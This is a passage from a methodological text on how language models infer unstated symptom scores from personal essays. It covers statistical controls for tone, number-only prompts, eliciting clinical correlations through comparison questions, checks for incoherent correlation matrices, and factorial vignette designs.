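A writer may not mention appetite because there is nothing wrong with it. In the printed example, GPT-4's explanations of its scores for sleep, appetite and suicidal thoughts all begin with "No explicit mention", but it gave sleep and appetite a 1 and suicidal thoughts a 0. This may be sensible, since some symptoms are more common than others. But the prompt did not explain what an omission meant, so GPT-4 had to make its own assumption.

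Statisticians call missing data informative when a value's absence helps predict the outcome. *Aligning Probabilistic Beliefs under Informative Missingness* (Kobayashi, Jeanselme and Joshi, 2025, revised 2026) tests how language models handle this in hospital records. The models used data from the first 48 hours of 500 emergency admissions to a coronary care unit to estimate each patient's risk of dying. Doctors there order some tests mainly when they suspect a patient is getting worse, so a missing test can be a good sign.

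The researchers compared four prompts. The first left out missing tests, and the second listed them as "Not measured". The third and fourth each added an instruction to the second. The third told the model to consider why values were missing and whether this was informative, and the fourth told it that a missing value meant a clinician had judged the patient stable.

The table shows the log-loss, a measure of error that heavily penalises confident wrong predictions. Lower is better, and predicting 50% for everyone gives 0.693.

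| Model | Left out | "Not measured" | Asked to consider why | Told it is a good sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 1.069 | 1.047 | 0.878 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.618 | 0.633 | 0.609 | 0.507 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.533 | 0.534 | 0.568 | 0.426 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.595 | 0.572 | 0.644 | 0.489 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.640 | 0.617 | 0.788 | 0.516 |
| MedGemma 27B | 0.643 | 0.649 | 0.763 | 0.595 |

Listing the missing tests changed the estimates for individual patients but made little difference on average. Information about which tests were missing was useful, because adding it to an ordinary logistic regression reduced the log-loss from 0.579 to 0.518. Asking the models to work out what the missing tests meant made the four largest models perform worse, and the larger Qwen models tended to raise their risk estimates when they should have lowered them. All six models improved when the prompt specified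 which way to adjust. This shows that the models could follow a correct instruction about missing data, but not that they would have interpreted the missing data correctly without it.

The right interpretation depends on who left the information out. Kobayashi and colleagues point out that when patients type in only part of a blood test, the gaps reflect their behaviour or medical knowledge. Omissions in a personal essay are more like these gaps than like those in a hospital record. A cardiology note may lack a blood pressure reading because the doctor thought it unnecessary or forgot to write it down.

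An essay that lists six other symptoms but not appetite is stronger evidence of normal eating than an essay that mentions only mood. A model that takes this into account will lower its inferred appetite score more when a writer mentions many other symptoms, which could offset the effect of those symptoms on the score. If leaving out appetite lowered every score by the same amount, only the constant in the regression would change.

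An analyst can test this by running Step 2 twice, adding to the prompt in one run that people usually mention the symptoms that trouble them, and in the other that they often leave such symptoms out. If a coefficient differs much between the two runs, it depends on an assumption about why a text doesn't mention a symptom, which the original prompt did not specify.

### A severity rating as a control

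The most direct way to control statistically for the tone of the text is to add a separate rating of it to the regression. A model rates the overall severity of each essay in a new call. If this rating measured T perfectly, the coefficient for the stated score would equal δ.

Controlling for a noisy rating removes only part of the bias. The table continues the example in which the model ignores the stated score and the slope without a control is 0.48. Reliability is the share of the rating's variance that comes from T, and the rest is noise unrelated to the stated score.

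| Reliability of the severity rating | Coefficient for the stated score |
|---|---|
| No rating | 0.48 |
| .50 | 0.40 |
| .80 | 0.27 |
| .90 | 0.17 |
| .95 | 0.10 |
| 1.00 | 0 |

A reliability of .80 would be respectable for a psychological questionnaire, but here it leaves more than half of the bias. The stated score still has a coefficient because it contains information about T that the rating lacks. Lin notes that measurement error weakens the correlation between two measures. In a control variable, it can also make another predictor look too important.

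Averaging four ratings with a reliability of .80 each would reduce the coefficient to 0.11 if their errors were independent. Repeated calls to the same model are unlikely to have independent errors. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, repeated calls made scores more consistent but did not bring them up to human accuracy. Different models or prompts should give more independent errors. With two such ratings, the analyst can also use instrumental-variables regression, in which one rating corrects for the noise in the other. This would give the correct coefficient of 0 in this example.

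Controlling for severity can also remove too much. Suppose a sentence about bad sleep leads GPT-4 to infer more severe depression and therefore raise its appetite estimate. This is integration, because changing the sentence would change the estimate. But the sleep problem also raises the severity rating, so controlling for that rating removes part of the effect. Rating severity after deleting the essay's passages about sleep reduces this overcorrection.

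### Text embeddings as controls

A severity rating captures only one aspect of an essay. A text embedding, which can also reflect wording, topic and style, is a long list of numbers that a language model computes from a text, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. *When Can We Work in Embedding Space?* (2026) gives two conditions for an embedding to be an adequate control: it must have enough dimensions to represent whatever in the text causes the bias, and it must capture that information. An embedding that mainly reflects topic would be a poor control for tone, however many numbers it contained.

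A very detailed embedding creates another problem because it can also encode the factor under study, as *The Confounder Trap* (Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky, 2026) shows. If embeddings record that writers sleep badly, there may be no essays with similar embeddings by writers who sleep well, which leaves the analyst with nothing to compare them with. The paper gives an upper limit on the share of texts that remain comparable. If the best possible classifier had a 1% error rate when predicting from the embedding whether an essay reports bad sleep, at most 10% of the essays would have a predicted probability of bad sleep between 10% and 90%.

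Neubrander and colleagues propose removing the words that define the factor before computing the embedding. For the depression essays, the passages that GPT-4 quoted in Step 1 are a natural choice for removal. Deleting them is safer than replacing them with a marker, since the marker itself could show that the writer had mentioned sleep. Even after deletion, a remark about needing three coffees to get through the morning could reveal the sleep problem.

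Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, describe the same trade-off, but they leave the text unchanged and remove information about the factor from its embedding. They designed this method for texts in which a researcher has deliberately strengthened or weakened a feature. A linear version would have no effect in the depression regression, because once the controls no longer correlate with stated sleep, the sleep coefficient returns to its value without them, 0.48 in the example. The underlying problem, as Neubrander and colleagues explain, is that the features to control for also predict the factor. Bleak essays more often report bad sleep, so removing everything related to sleep also removes much of the bleakness.

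Sample size also limits the use of embeddings. They often have hundreds of dimensions, and only 108 essays in the depression study state a sleep problem. The analyst would have to reduce the embedding to a few dimensions or use a penalty such as ridge regression, and either choice can discard some of the information about tone.

A sensitivity analysis shows how much the information that an embedding loses could change a coefficient. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (2024) treats this lost information as an omitted variable. The analyst chooses how strongly it might be related to the outcome and to the factor under study, and the method gives upper and lower bounds for the effect. If a modest amount of lost information could reduce the sleep coefficient to zero, the coefficient is weak evidence of integration.

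### Shuffling scores between essays

An analyst can also test the role of severity by shuffling the stated sleep scores among essays with similar severity ratings and refitting the regression. Shuffling this way keeps the link between sleep and severity but separates each essay from its own sleep score. In the example with a slope of 0.48 and no integration, shuffling among essays with the same T would leave the slope at 0.48 on average.

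This test needs no new scores for the symptoms, but it is not very sensitive. If the entire slope of 0.48 came from integration, shuffling would reduce it only to about 0.38, because essays with the same severity already have similar sleep scores. With so few essays that state sleep, chance could easily hide a drop of that size. A noisy severity rating is a problem here too, because it groups together essays that differ in T.

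A stronger version uses a two-stage design. In the second stage, the analyst gives GPT-4 each essay with the stated scores of another writer, chosen at random from those who mentioned the same symptoms. The scores are then unrelated to the essay's tone, so Cov(T, S) is zero and the slope equals δ, the effect of the supplied scores.

The drawback is that the supplied score may contradict the essay. If the essay describes lying awake until three and the sleep score is 0, GPT-4 may ignore the score and rely on the essay. A slope near zero could therefore mean either that GPT-4 does not use information about sleep or that it relied on the essay instead of the score. Leaving the essay out of the prompt avoids this conflict.

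## Replacing the essay with numbers

An analyst can keep Step 2 of the depression study but take away the essay, so that GPT-4 receives only the stated scores:

> Depressed mood: 2. Sleep problems: 3. Estimate this person's score for appetite change.

Replacing the essay with numbers comes close to Hoffman's conditions, in which a judge saw only a fixed set of values. It removes the shared-text bias, because bleak wording can no longer raise both the sleep score and the appetite estimate. If the estimate changes consistently with the sleep score over repeated runs, GPT-4 must be using the score.

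The two remaining influences are similar wording in the symptom descriptions and the associations GPT-4 learned in training, for example that people who sleep badly often lose their appetite. The analyst usually hopes to measure these associations.

The easiest version for the depression study reuses the stated scores from the 955 essays. GPT-4 estimates the missing scores from these alone, and the analyst fits the same nine equations again. If a coefficient disappears without the essays, it must have depended on their text.

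A coefficient that stays the same is harder to interpret. In the earlier example, the model ignored the stated score and used only the severity of the essay, with an effect of 0.6, but the slope was still 0.48. Without an essay, the model might guess the severity from the score. The best guess is 0.8 times the score, so the estimate would rise by 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48 for each point. The slope is the same in both cases, although the model uses the score only when it has no essay. A test with numbers therefore shows what a model can infer from the scores, but an analyst needs other evidence about what it does with an essay.

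### Predicting questionnaires from 20 answers

*From Five Dimensions to Many* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of inference with personality questionnaires. The data came from 816 people in China who had filled in ten questionnaires online during the COVID-19 pandemic. One was a 20-item test of the Big Five, a standard set of broad personality traits that includes neuroticism. The other nine covered topics such as stress, coping, anxiety, resilience and self-compassion.

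Each prompt listed one person's 20 answers in a form like "You have frequent mood swings: Agree". The model had to role-play that person and answer every item on the other questionnaires. Liu and colleagues then calculated how strongly each Big Five trait correlated with each of the other scales, once in people's real answers and once in the model's predictions.

For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the two sets of correlations were closely related, with an R² of .92. Regressing the model's correlations on the human ones gave a slope of 1.42, so a correlation of .30 among people corresponded to roughly .43 among the predictions. All 12 model configurations had slopes above 1. Gemini's slope hardly changed when the researchers shuffled the 20 answers (1.41) or asked for each prediction in a separate call (1.42), so earlier answers in the same reply are unlikely to have caused the steep slope.

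The models had seen none of the 816 people's other answers, so the match shows that they had learned which traits tend to go together. They were much less accurate about individuals. In the main condition, the average correlation between predicted and real scores was .37 for Gemini and .44 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

To find out how much of the match could come from wording, Liu and colleagues built a baseline from a model that search engines use to rank documents by relevance. The model rated how similar each Big Five item was to each target item, and they used these ratings as fixed weights in a linear equation. The baseline's correlations matched the human ones with an R² of only .52.

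Gemini did better than this particular measure of similarity, but the gap doesn't show how much wording can explain, because a model built to rank documents is a fairly weak test. Hommel and Arslan, in *Language models accurately infer correlations between psychological items and scales*, report good predictions from the text of the items alone. A stronger baseline would use a model trained to predict such correlations.

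### Why the correlations come out too strong

Liu and colleagues attribute the slope above 1 to a "more sophisticated, abstract reasoning process", partly because the wording baseline had a slope of only .99. But much simpler predictors also produce slopes above 1. In this invented example, the prediction is the average appetite score of people with the same sleep score:

| Person | Sleep | Actual appetite | Predicted appetite |
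|---|---|---|---|
| K | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| L | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| M | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| N | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Sleep correlates at .45 with actual appetite and at 1 with predicted appetite. K and L have the same sleep score but different appetites, and a prediction based only on sleep can't reproduce that difference. If the same equation predicted fatigue from sleep, predicted fatigue and predicted appetite would also correlate perfectly, however weakly actual fatigue and appetite are related.

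In a linear regression with several inputs, each input's correlation with the predicted scores is 1/R times its correlation with the actual scores, where R is the correlation between the predicted and actual scores. An R of .70 would give a slope of 1.43, about the same as Gemini's.

The regression coefficient is not inflated in this way. In the table, appetite rises by an average of 0.5 per point of sleep in both columns. The depression study's coefficients are therefore not affected if they are in raw points, but standardised coefficients can be inflated because they depend on the spread of the predicted scores.

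The wording baseline also produced correlations that were too strong. A slope depends on both how well two sets of numbers agree and how widely each is spread. Dividing the slope by the square root of R² gives the ratio of their spreads. By this calculation, Gemini's correlations were 1.48 times as spread out as the human ones, and the baseline's were 1.37 times. The baseline's slope was near 1 mainly because its correlations followed the human pattern poorly.

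Liu and colleagues offer a different explanation, which is that language models act as "idealized participants" who filter out the random error in people's answers. To test it, they added increasing amounts of random noise to the predictions of an ordinary linear regression, and the slope fell from 1.55 to 1.12. This shows that a lack of random variation raises the slope. But the linear regression began with a steeper slope than Gemini's, even though it does no psychological reasoning.

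Statisticians see the same effect when they fill in missing data with predicted values. In *Ad-hoc solutions*, 24% of the ozone measurements are missing, and filling them in with values predicted from sunlight raises the correlation between ozone and sunlight from .35 to .39. *Ad-hoc solutions* calls this method "probably the most dangerous" of those it covers, because it makes the data look better than they are. Its remedy is to add a random draw to each prediction, much as Liu and colleagues did.

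Noise also explains why models with steeper slopes predicted individuals better. Across models, slope and accuracy were almost perfectly related (R² = .95), and Liu and colleagues conclude that the amplification is a "core functional mechanism". However, random variation in a model's answers lowers both, so they would be correlated even if amplification did not improve the predictions.

Liu and colleagues' best evidence for the noise-filtering idea is that the slopes fell to about 1 when they corrected the human correlations for unreliable answers. But they did not correct the model's correlations, even though its answers were not perfectly consistent either, with an average Cronbach's alpha of .87 compared with .75 for people. Correcting both sets of correlations with these averages would leave a slope of about 1.2 for correlations among the target scales. When they kept only the 309 people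 who had not rushed their answers, the human correlations became just 8% stronger.

Random error also accounts for only part of what the predictions miss. Two people who give the same 20 answers may really differ in resilience, and more careful measurement would not remove that difference.

Earlier language models also exaggerated correlations, even when they weren't predicting anyone's answers. *Deep Lexical Hypothesis* (2022) compared correlations between personality words in 18 such models with those in survey ratings, and found that the models' correlations had very similar directions but much larger magnitudes.

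In practice, simulated answers risk producing false findings. *Plausible but Not Valid* (Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė, 2026) gave 37 models profiles of real Lithuanian employees and had the models answer 68 questionnaire items. Each simulated person's answers varied less than a real person's, with a standard deviation of 0.79 compared with 1.19. The study also tested seven indirect effects, in which one variable influences another through a third. None appeared in the human data, but four were significant in the simulated data. The best model scored 0.81 on a combined measure of similarity to human data, while a Gaussian copula, a purely statistical method fitted to other employees' answers, scored 0.82.

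### Which answers the models relied on

Liu and colleagues also studied the reasoning that the models wrote before answering. Other language models read this reasoning and listed the Big Five items it relied on. The researchers compared these lists with the weights in a regression trained on people's real answers. The lists and the regression weights correlated at .98 when the researchers added up the items for each trait, but at only .21 across the 20 separate items.

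They conclude that the models identify the right trait but do not distinguish between the items that measure it. The first claim rests on correlations of only five values each, and one dominant trait can make such a correlation very high. Suppose the regression gives neuroticism 60% of the weight and each of the other four traits 10%, while the model gives neuroticism 60% and the others 12%, 8%, 13% and 7%. The two profiles correlate at .99, although they agree only about neuroticism.

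The wording baseline reached .79 at the trait level, which by itself would not be significant with five values. Liu and colleagues averaged over many scales, so the difference between .98 and .79 may well be real. The difference would be more convincing if it held without the most important trait.

The low item-level figure is also ambiguous. Items that measure the same trait are correlated, which makes their regression weights less precise, so some of the disagreement may come from the regression rather than the models. Refitting the regression on two random halves of the 816 people would show how closely the item weights from the two halves agree.

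The models often summarised a person before answering, in one case as "sensitive, prone to worry, imaginative, and relatively pessimistic". Liu and colleagues tested these summaries as inputs:

| Input | Gemini: slope | Gemini: average accuracy (r) | Claude: slope | Claude: average accuracy (r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary only | 1.33 | .345 | 1.54 | .403 |
| 20 answers only | 1.41 | .374 | 1.62 | .442 |
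| Both | 1.44 | .389 | 1.65 | .445 |

A few lines of description were almost as useful as the 20 answers. This matters for the essay problem because a model given only numbers may write its own short portrait and answer from it. The portrait depends on the numbers, so its influence counts as integration, but it can still act as a single general impression that affects every estimate.

Liu and colleagues attribute the small gain from using both inputs to "emergent, second-order information" in the summary. But a summary of 20 answers can't contain anything about the person that the answers lack. It may help just by saving the model some work or giving it a second attempt.

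Their data would also support the kind of regression that the depression study needed. All 816 people answered all 20 items, so an analyst could regress each predicted score on the 20 answers without filling in missing answers.

### Comparing three patients

Role-play asks the model for a score. Kabus, Kordtomeikel and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting associations between clinical variables from LLMs via comparison questions across populations*, asked it only to make a choice. In each question, the model saw three invented patients and decided whether Patient 3 was more similar to Patient 1 or Patient 2. It knew one measurement for all three and a second measurement only for Patient 3:

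| | Lung function (FEV1) | Gas transfer (DLCO) |
|---|---|---|
| Patient 1 | −0.5 | missing |
| Patient 2 | 0.5 | missing |
| Patient 3 | −0.2 | 0.6 |

The numbers are z-scores, which give the number of standard deviations above or below the population average. FEV1 is the amount of air a person can blow out in one second, and DLCO measures how well gas passes from the lungs into the blood. Patient 3's FEV1 is closer to Patient 1's than to Patient 2's, but if the model associates good gas transfer with good lung function, the DLCO score of 0.6 may lead it to choose Patient 2.

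Kabus and colleagues varied both of Patient 3's values over a grid and recorded the choices of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. A logistic regression then gave a slope for each value. To turn the slopes into a correlation, the researchers assumed that the model treats the known value x as a slightly noisy measurement and combines it with a prediction from the extra value z:

estimate = w₁ × x + w₂ × (a + b × z)

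Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights that the model gives to the measurement and the prediction. The slope b of the prediction is the correlation ρ times SD(x)/SD(z). The model chooses Patient 2 more often the further the estimate lies above the midpoint between Patients 1 and 2. If c is the strength of that tendency, the logistic slope is c × w₁ for x and c × w₂ × b for z. Dividing the second by the first removes c:

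slope ratio = (w₂/w₁) × (SD(x)/SD(z)) × ρ

This ratio depends on the units of measurement, so Kabus and colleagues also reversed the question, giving z for all three patients and x only for Patient 3. The reversed ratio contains the factor SD(z)/SD(x), so multiplying the two ratios cancels the units and leaves ρ² times the two weight ratios. They took the square root of the product and gave it the sign of the slope ratios. If the ratios were 0.5 and 0.8, the product would be 0.40 and the estimated correlation .63.

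The weights do not cancel, however. According to the paper's own equations for z-scores, w₂/w₁ equals σ²/(σ² + 1 − ρ²), where σ² is the variance of the measurement noise. This ratio is never above 1, so the method should underestimate correlations. If σ² is 0.25 in both directions, the method would estimate a correlation of .60 as .17.

The formula works under a different account of the model's choices. Suppose the model follows the prompt's instruction to fill in the missing values for Patients 1 and 2 before comparing them. Using a correlation of .50, it gives them DLCO values of −0.25 and 0.25, then picks the patient at the shorter distance on both measurements. In the example above, it would choose Patient 2. For z-scores, this procedure gives a slope ratio of exactly ρ in each direction.

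Both accounts predict that the choices will change smoothly over the grid, as the real choices did. But a slope ratio of .17 means a correlation of .17 under one account and .60 under the other, so an analyst can trust the sign of an estimate more than its size.

The prompt may also have affected the size. It reminded the model that "clinical variables and biomarkers tend to be highly correlated", which resembles the instruction in Step 2 of the depression study. Running the questions without that reminder would show how much it matters.

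The main results concern chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), in which damaged airways or lung tissue make it hard to breathe out. Three measures of how fast patients can blow out air correlated closely with one another (.68 to .73). DLCO correlated at .68 with KCO, which is DLCO adjusted for lung volume. FEV1/FVC, the share of a full breath that a patient can blow out in one second, correlated at −.55 with total lung capacity (TLC). This negative correlation fits COPD, because air trapped behind narrowed airways tends to enlarge the lungs.

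Several of the strongest correlations are between measures that share part of a name or a formula, such as FEV1 and FEV1/FVC. Such measures are also related in patients, so these correlations could reflect either medical knowledge or a response to similar labels. The correlation between FEV1/FVC and TLC is more informative.

For multiple sclerosis the correlations were weaker, with a maximum of .40. A smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, gave a similar pattern with slightly lower values.

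### Asking for the number directly

A much simpler method is to ask the model, "What is the correlation between FEV1 and TLC in these patients?" Kabus and colleagues asked each such question 50 times. The answers typically had standard deviations between 0.1 and 0.3. For air pollution and TLC, they fell into two clusters, one positive and one negative. The 95% intervals from the comparison questions were narrower.

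That comparison favours the longer method, because it sets the spread of single answers against the uncertainty of an estimate based on hundreds of choices. The average of 50 direct answers with a standard deviation of 0.2 would have a 95% interval of about ±0.06. Direct questions also require fewer requests than the comparison questions, which needed 52,545 requests to the larger model for both diseases. The study doesn't test either method against patient data, so it can't show which is more accurate.

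Direct answers about personality can be quite good. *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items* reports that GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus beat most laypeople and academic experts at predicting individual correlations. When the researchers took the median answer in each group, though, the experts and PersonalityMap, a network built for the task, both did better than the two language models.

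Regression coefficients appear to be harder to estimate. *Linear-LLM-SCM* (Yamaoka, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) gave four models diagrams showing which variables influence which, and asked for the size of each effect. Other researchers had already estimated the coefficients for all seven diagrams from data. The three larger models' answers varied across 25 runs, even at temperature 0. The smallest model was more consistent but less accurate.

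Yamaoka and colleagues also made four versions of a household spending diagram, each with a false link added. Gemini 2.5 Flash's average distance from the reference coefficients rose from 1.00 to between 1.24 and 1.99, while GPT-5.4's fell from 1.96 to between 0.90 and 1.74. The paper advises against using such estimates in real healthcare.

A model may give an accurate correlation between sleep and appetite, such as .40, and then not use sleep when it estimates a patient's appetite. Kabus and colleagues give this as a reason to study the model's choices, which are closer to how a clinic would use it.

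### Changing the described population

Kabus and colleagues then used invariant causal prediction to see whether the correlations could show what the model treats as a cause. This method compares the same relationship in several populations. If smoking damages gas transfer, a given amount of smoking should have a similar effect among heavy and light smokers. A correlation that exists only because of a third factor is more likely to differ between populations.

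The method normally requires patient data from each population. Kabus and colleagues instead described three populations in the prompt:

| Described population | Smoking | Air pollution | Body mass index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic patients with a long smoking history | +1.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| City residents exposed to polluted air | −0.5 | +1.5 | −0.2 |
| Rural patients from an obesity clinic | −0.5 | −0.8 | +1.5 |

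They estimated the correlations separately for each description and converted them into regression slopes. For each lung measure, they tested every combination of the three possible causes and kept the combinations whose slopes did not differ significantly between populations. They counted a factor as a likely cause only if it appeared in every combination they kept.

Three links remained: smoking to DLCO, air pollution to TLC, and body mass index to R5–R20, a measure of airway resistance. The first is the most secure, because smoking alone passed with a p-value of .72 and every other combination for DLCO had a p-value of .000.

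The other two links depend on the cut-off the researchers chose. A combination passed if its p-value was above .05. The two supporting the link to TLC had p-values of .052 and .061, and the only one supporting the link to R5–R20 had a p-value of .056. With a cut-off of .10, both links would disappear. A combination is also more likely to pass when the estimates are imprecise, because the test then has less power to detect a difference.

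The test found no cause for FEV1/FVC, although smoking is the best-known cause of obstructed airways. All seven combinations failed, including smoking alone (p = .003). One possible reason is that a correlation depends on how much people in a population vary. If everyone smokes about the same amount, smoking will correlate weakly with lung function, even if each cigarette does as much harm as it does in other populations.

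The surviving links apply to gpt-oss-120b's choices under three descriptions. An analyst could also vary the description for depression, by telling a model that the scores come from students, night-shift workers or patients at a sleep clinic. If the coefficient from sleep to fatigue stayed stable across these groups, that would show it doesn't depend on one assumed population.

### Correlations that cannot all be true

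Correlations estimated one pair at a time may not fit together. If two measures correlate strongly with each other, they must have fairly similar correlations with a third. For three correlations r, s and t, the exact condition is that this determinant is not negative:

1 + 2rst − r² − s² − t²

Kabus and colleagues report correlations of .67 between FEV1/FVC and DLCO, −.55 between FEV1/FVC and TLC, and .75 between DLCO and TLC. The determinant of this correlation matrix is 1 − 0.553 − 1.314, or about −0.87. A correlation matrix cannot have a negative determinant, so no group of patients could have all three correlations.

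The three correlations can't all hold, because they would imply a negative variance. Across patients, the variance of the FEV1/FVC z-score minus the DLCO z-score plus the TLC z-score would be 3 − 2 × (.67 + .55 + .75) = −0.94. Given the other two correlations, the one between FEV1/FVC and TLC would have to lie between .01 and .99.

The nine lung measures form 84 sets of three, and four of these fail the test:

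| Measures | First and second | First and third | Second and third | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEV1/FVC, DLCO, TLC | .67 | −.55 | .75 | −0.87 |
| FEV1/FVC, FEV1, TLC | .69 | −.55 | .55 | −0.50 |
| FEV1/FVC, FEF25–75, TLC | .73 | −.55 | .42 | −0.35 |
| DLCO, KCO, TLC | .68 | .75 | −.09 | −0.12 |

(FEF25–75 is the average flow in the middle of a breath out.)

All four sets include TLC, which suggests that the model's answers about lung capacity are the main problem. The test can't show which value is wrong. Making the −.55 positive would fix the first three sets, but that value has the medically expected sign. Lowering the correlations between TLC and the other measures may be the better fix.

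The 80 sets that pass are weak evidence of coherence. *Analysis of a five-factor capital market model* (2022) shows that about 62% of triples would pass even if someone drew each correlation at random between −1 and 1. Many of the lung correlations are also close to zero, which makes the condition easy to meet.

Rounding is far too small to explain the worst failure, and the bias towards zero in the paper's equations makes the failure harder to explain. If the model's true correlations are stronger than the estimates and have the same signs, the determinant is even lower. More likely, the model uses different associations for different pairs, perhaps trapped air when it compares FEV1/FVC with TLC and generally healthy lungs when it compares DLCO with TLC.

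Incoherent correlations can invalidate any later calculation that combines them. If an analyst used the three values to predict FEV1/FVC from DLCO and TLC, the standardised coefficients would be 2.47 and −2.41, and the equation would explain 298% of the variance. The invariance test also computes regression slopes from pairwise correlations, so the same check should come before it. The failures in the table do not show that the test's results are wrong, because its predictors were different ones (smoking, pollution and body mass index).

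*Ad-hoc solutions* warns that the same problem can arise without language models, when an analyst calculates each correlation from whichever rows contain both variables. Liu and colleagues' correlations can't have this problem because they all come from one complete table of predicted answers. The depression study's nine equations come from different sets of essays, so their coefficients may not describe one consistent set of relationships.

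For more than three variables, the analyst can compute the eigenvalues of the whole correlation matrix. A negative eigenvalue means that the correlations cannot all be true at once. Software can find the nearest valid matrix, but this changes the model's answers to make them consistent. The analyst can avoid the problem by asking the model to estimate all the missing measurements for each invented patient, then calculating every correlation from the same complete table.

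## Changing one stated factor at a time

A prompt that contains only numbers leaves out the essay, which is what a clinic would give the model. An analyst can keep the text and avoid the bias by writing the cases and randomly choosing the facts in each one.

The bias in the slope was γ × Cov(T, S) / Var(S) in the earlier formula. This bias arises because people who report bad sleep also tend to write bleak essays. If a coin flip decides whether a case describes good or bad sleep, then on average bad sleep is no more common in bleak texts than in cheerful ones, so the average bias is zero. The model that ignored the stated score and still produced a slope of 0.48 would now produce a slope near zero.

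A sentence about lying awake until four by itself makes a text a little bleaker, and the slope still includes any effect of that bleaker tone. It should, because the effect comes from the stated factor and not from the rest of the essay.

Writing the cases also removes several problems with the depression study's data. The analyst decides which cases mention appetite, so selection by the essay writers cannot distort the coefficients. The analyst also knows what every case states, and so does not have to fill in missing values with means. Rare symptoms can appear as often as the analyst likes. Hardly any of the essays stated slowed or restless movement, but half the cases in an experiment could.

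### Writing the cases

A study of inferred appetite might vary four things:

| Factor | Versions |
|---|---|
| Sleep | not mentioned; sleeps well; sleeps badly some nights; sleeps badly nearly every night |
| Mood | fine; low most days |
| Concentration | fine; loses track of conversations |
| Tone of the rest of the text | plain; bleak |

Crossing the factors gives 4 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32 combinations. Because "not mentioned" and "sleeps well" are separate versions, the analyst can distinguish the effect of mentioning sleep from the effect of how poor the sleep is. Tone is also a factor, so the analyst can compare its coefficient with the one for sleep.

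Each combination needs a story around it, with details such as a job, a family and a recent event. The study has 48 stories, each used for four randomly chosen combinations, which makes 192 cases. Each version of a factor should also have several wordings. Otherwise, a coefficient for "I lie awake until four" might reflect the number or the phrase "lie awake" instead of the sleep problem.

No case may mention appetite, even through indirect hints such as a skipped lunch or a loose belt, which give the model evidence about eating. These hints are easy to miss, so a person should read every case. The model should also label the symptoms in each one, so that researchers can confirm it treats sleep as stated and appetite as unstated.

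The model then scores each case in a new conversation, perhaps ten times at a temperature above 0. The regression has one column for each version of sleep except "not mentioned", which is the reference, and one column for each of the other factors.

Ten answers to the same case provide less evidence than ten independent answers. If they correlate at .80, the 1,920 answers in this study contain about as much information as 234 independent ones. The regression should therefore cluster standard errors by case to account for this correlation. Here, four cases share each story, so clustering by story is safer.

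Kapetanovic and colleagues made 24,000 calls to each judge model but used only 20 texts, which they treated as the units of analysis. Despite the many calls, the 95% interval for the effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5 ran from −1.14 to −0.25 points, and more calls would hardly have narrowed it.

Having very few cases is worse. Basu (2026), in *The Value Sensitivity Gap*, added 13 versions of a patient's wishes to two clinical cases and ran each combination once on four models. The models acknowledged the stated preferences every time, but their ratings of how aggressively to treat moved by an average of only 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. (This is 13% to 27% of the possible range, although the paper's text also gives 3% to 7%.) Two cases cannot show whether the size of the shift depends on the illness, and with one run per combination, readers cannot tell an unusual answer from a real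 effect.

The main result of the appetite study would be the difference in GPT-4's appetite estimates between the versions with good and very bad sleep. If the depression study's coefficient of .24 is in raw points, it predicts a difference of about 0.7 between stated sleep scores of 0 and 3. If the experiment found a difference of 0.2, that would suggest that most of the coefficient came from something other than the statement about sleep, provided that GPT-4 responds to the written cases much as it does to real essays.

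### Adding factors or combining them

A regression without interaction terms assumes that bad sleep has the same effect whatever else the text states. An interaction term tests this:

inferred appetite = constant + b₁ × low mood + b₂ × bad sleep + b₃ × (low mood × bad sleep)

The last product is 1 only when a case states both problems, so b₃ is the extra effect of having them together. Here are two invented sets of average appetite scores:

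| Stated problems | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Bad sleep only | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Low mood only | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Both | 1.2 | 1.8 |

For Model A, bad sleep adds 0.4 with or without low mood, so b₃ is 0. For Model B, bad sleep adds 0.4 without low mood and 1.0 with it, so b₃ is 0.6. Both models integrate the stated factors, since each factor changes the estimate, but the effect of bad sleep depends on low mood only in Model B. Model B might have learned that the two symptoms together suggest a depressive illness, while either alone has many other explanations.

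The questionnaire's scale can create an interaction by itself. Suppose a model's underlying estimate is 0.4 with neither problem, and each problem adds 0.5. The estimates are 0.4, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.4, so the effects are additive. Rounded to whole numbers, the estimates become 0, 1, 1 and 1, and b₃ is −1. Repeated sampling reduces this rounding error if the answers vary, and fitting an ordinal model is a way to check whether the interaction remains without assuming that the scale's steps are equal.

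Detecting an interaction also takes more data. With equal numbers of cases in the four groups, the standard error of b₃ is twice that of the average effect of sleep, so an interaction as large as that effect takes about four times as many cases to detect.

### What published experiments have varied

Social scientists call this design a factorial survey and its short descriptions vignettes. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) gave four such surveys to people and to 11 language models. Each survey had about 500 human participants, most of whom rated eight vignettes. Each model rated every vignette 200 times, and the researchers fitted one regression per model with standard errors clustered by vignette.

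In the survey about renting a home, participants imagined being a landlord and rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they were to invite an applicant to a viewing. They rated trans women 0.21 points lower than otherwise identical cisgender men. The base version of Llama 3.1 70B rated them 0.18 points lower, but the instruction-tuned version rated them 0.05 points higher, and instruction-tuned Mistral 7B rated them 0.15 points higher. In the hiring survey, a college degree raised instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B's rating by 0.79 points.

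In two other tests that mentioned social groups less directly, the same models still gave stereotyped answers. This led Weeber and colleagues to suspect that words such as "trans" trigger favourable responses learned in training, though they did not test this directly. If they are right, a coefficient can measure a reaction to a word instead of a judgment about the person. An experiment on suicidal thoughts should therefore include cases that express them without the word "suicidal".

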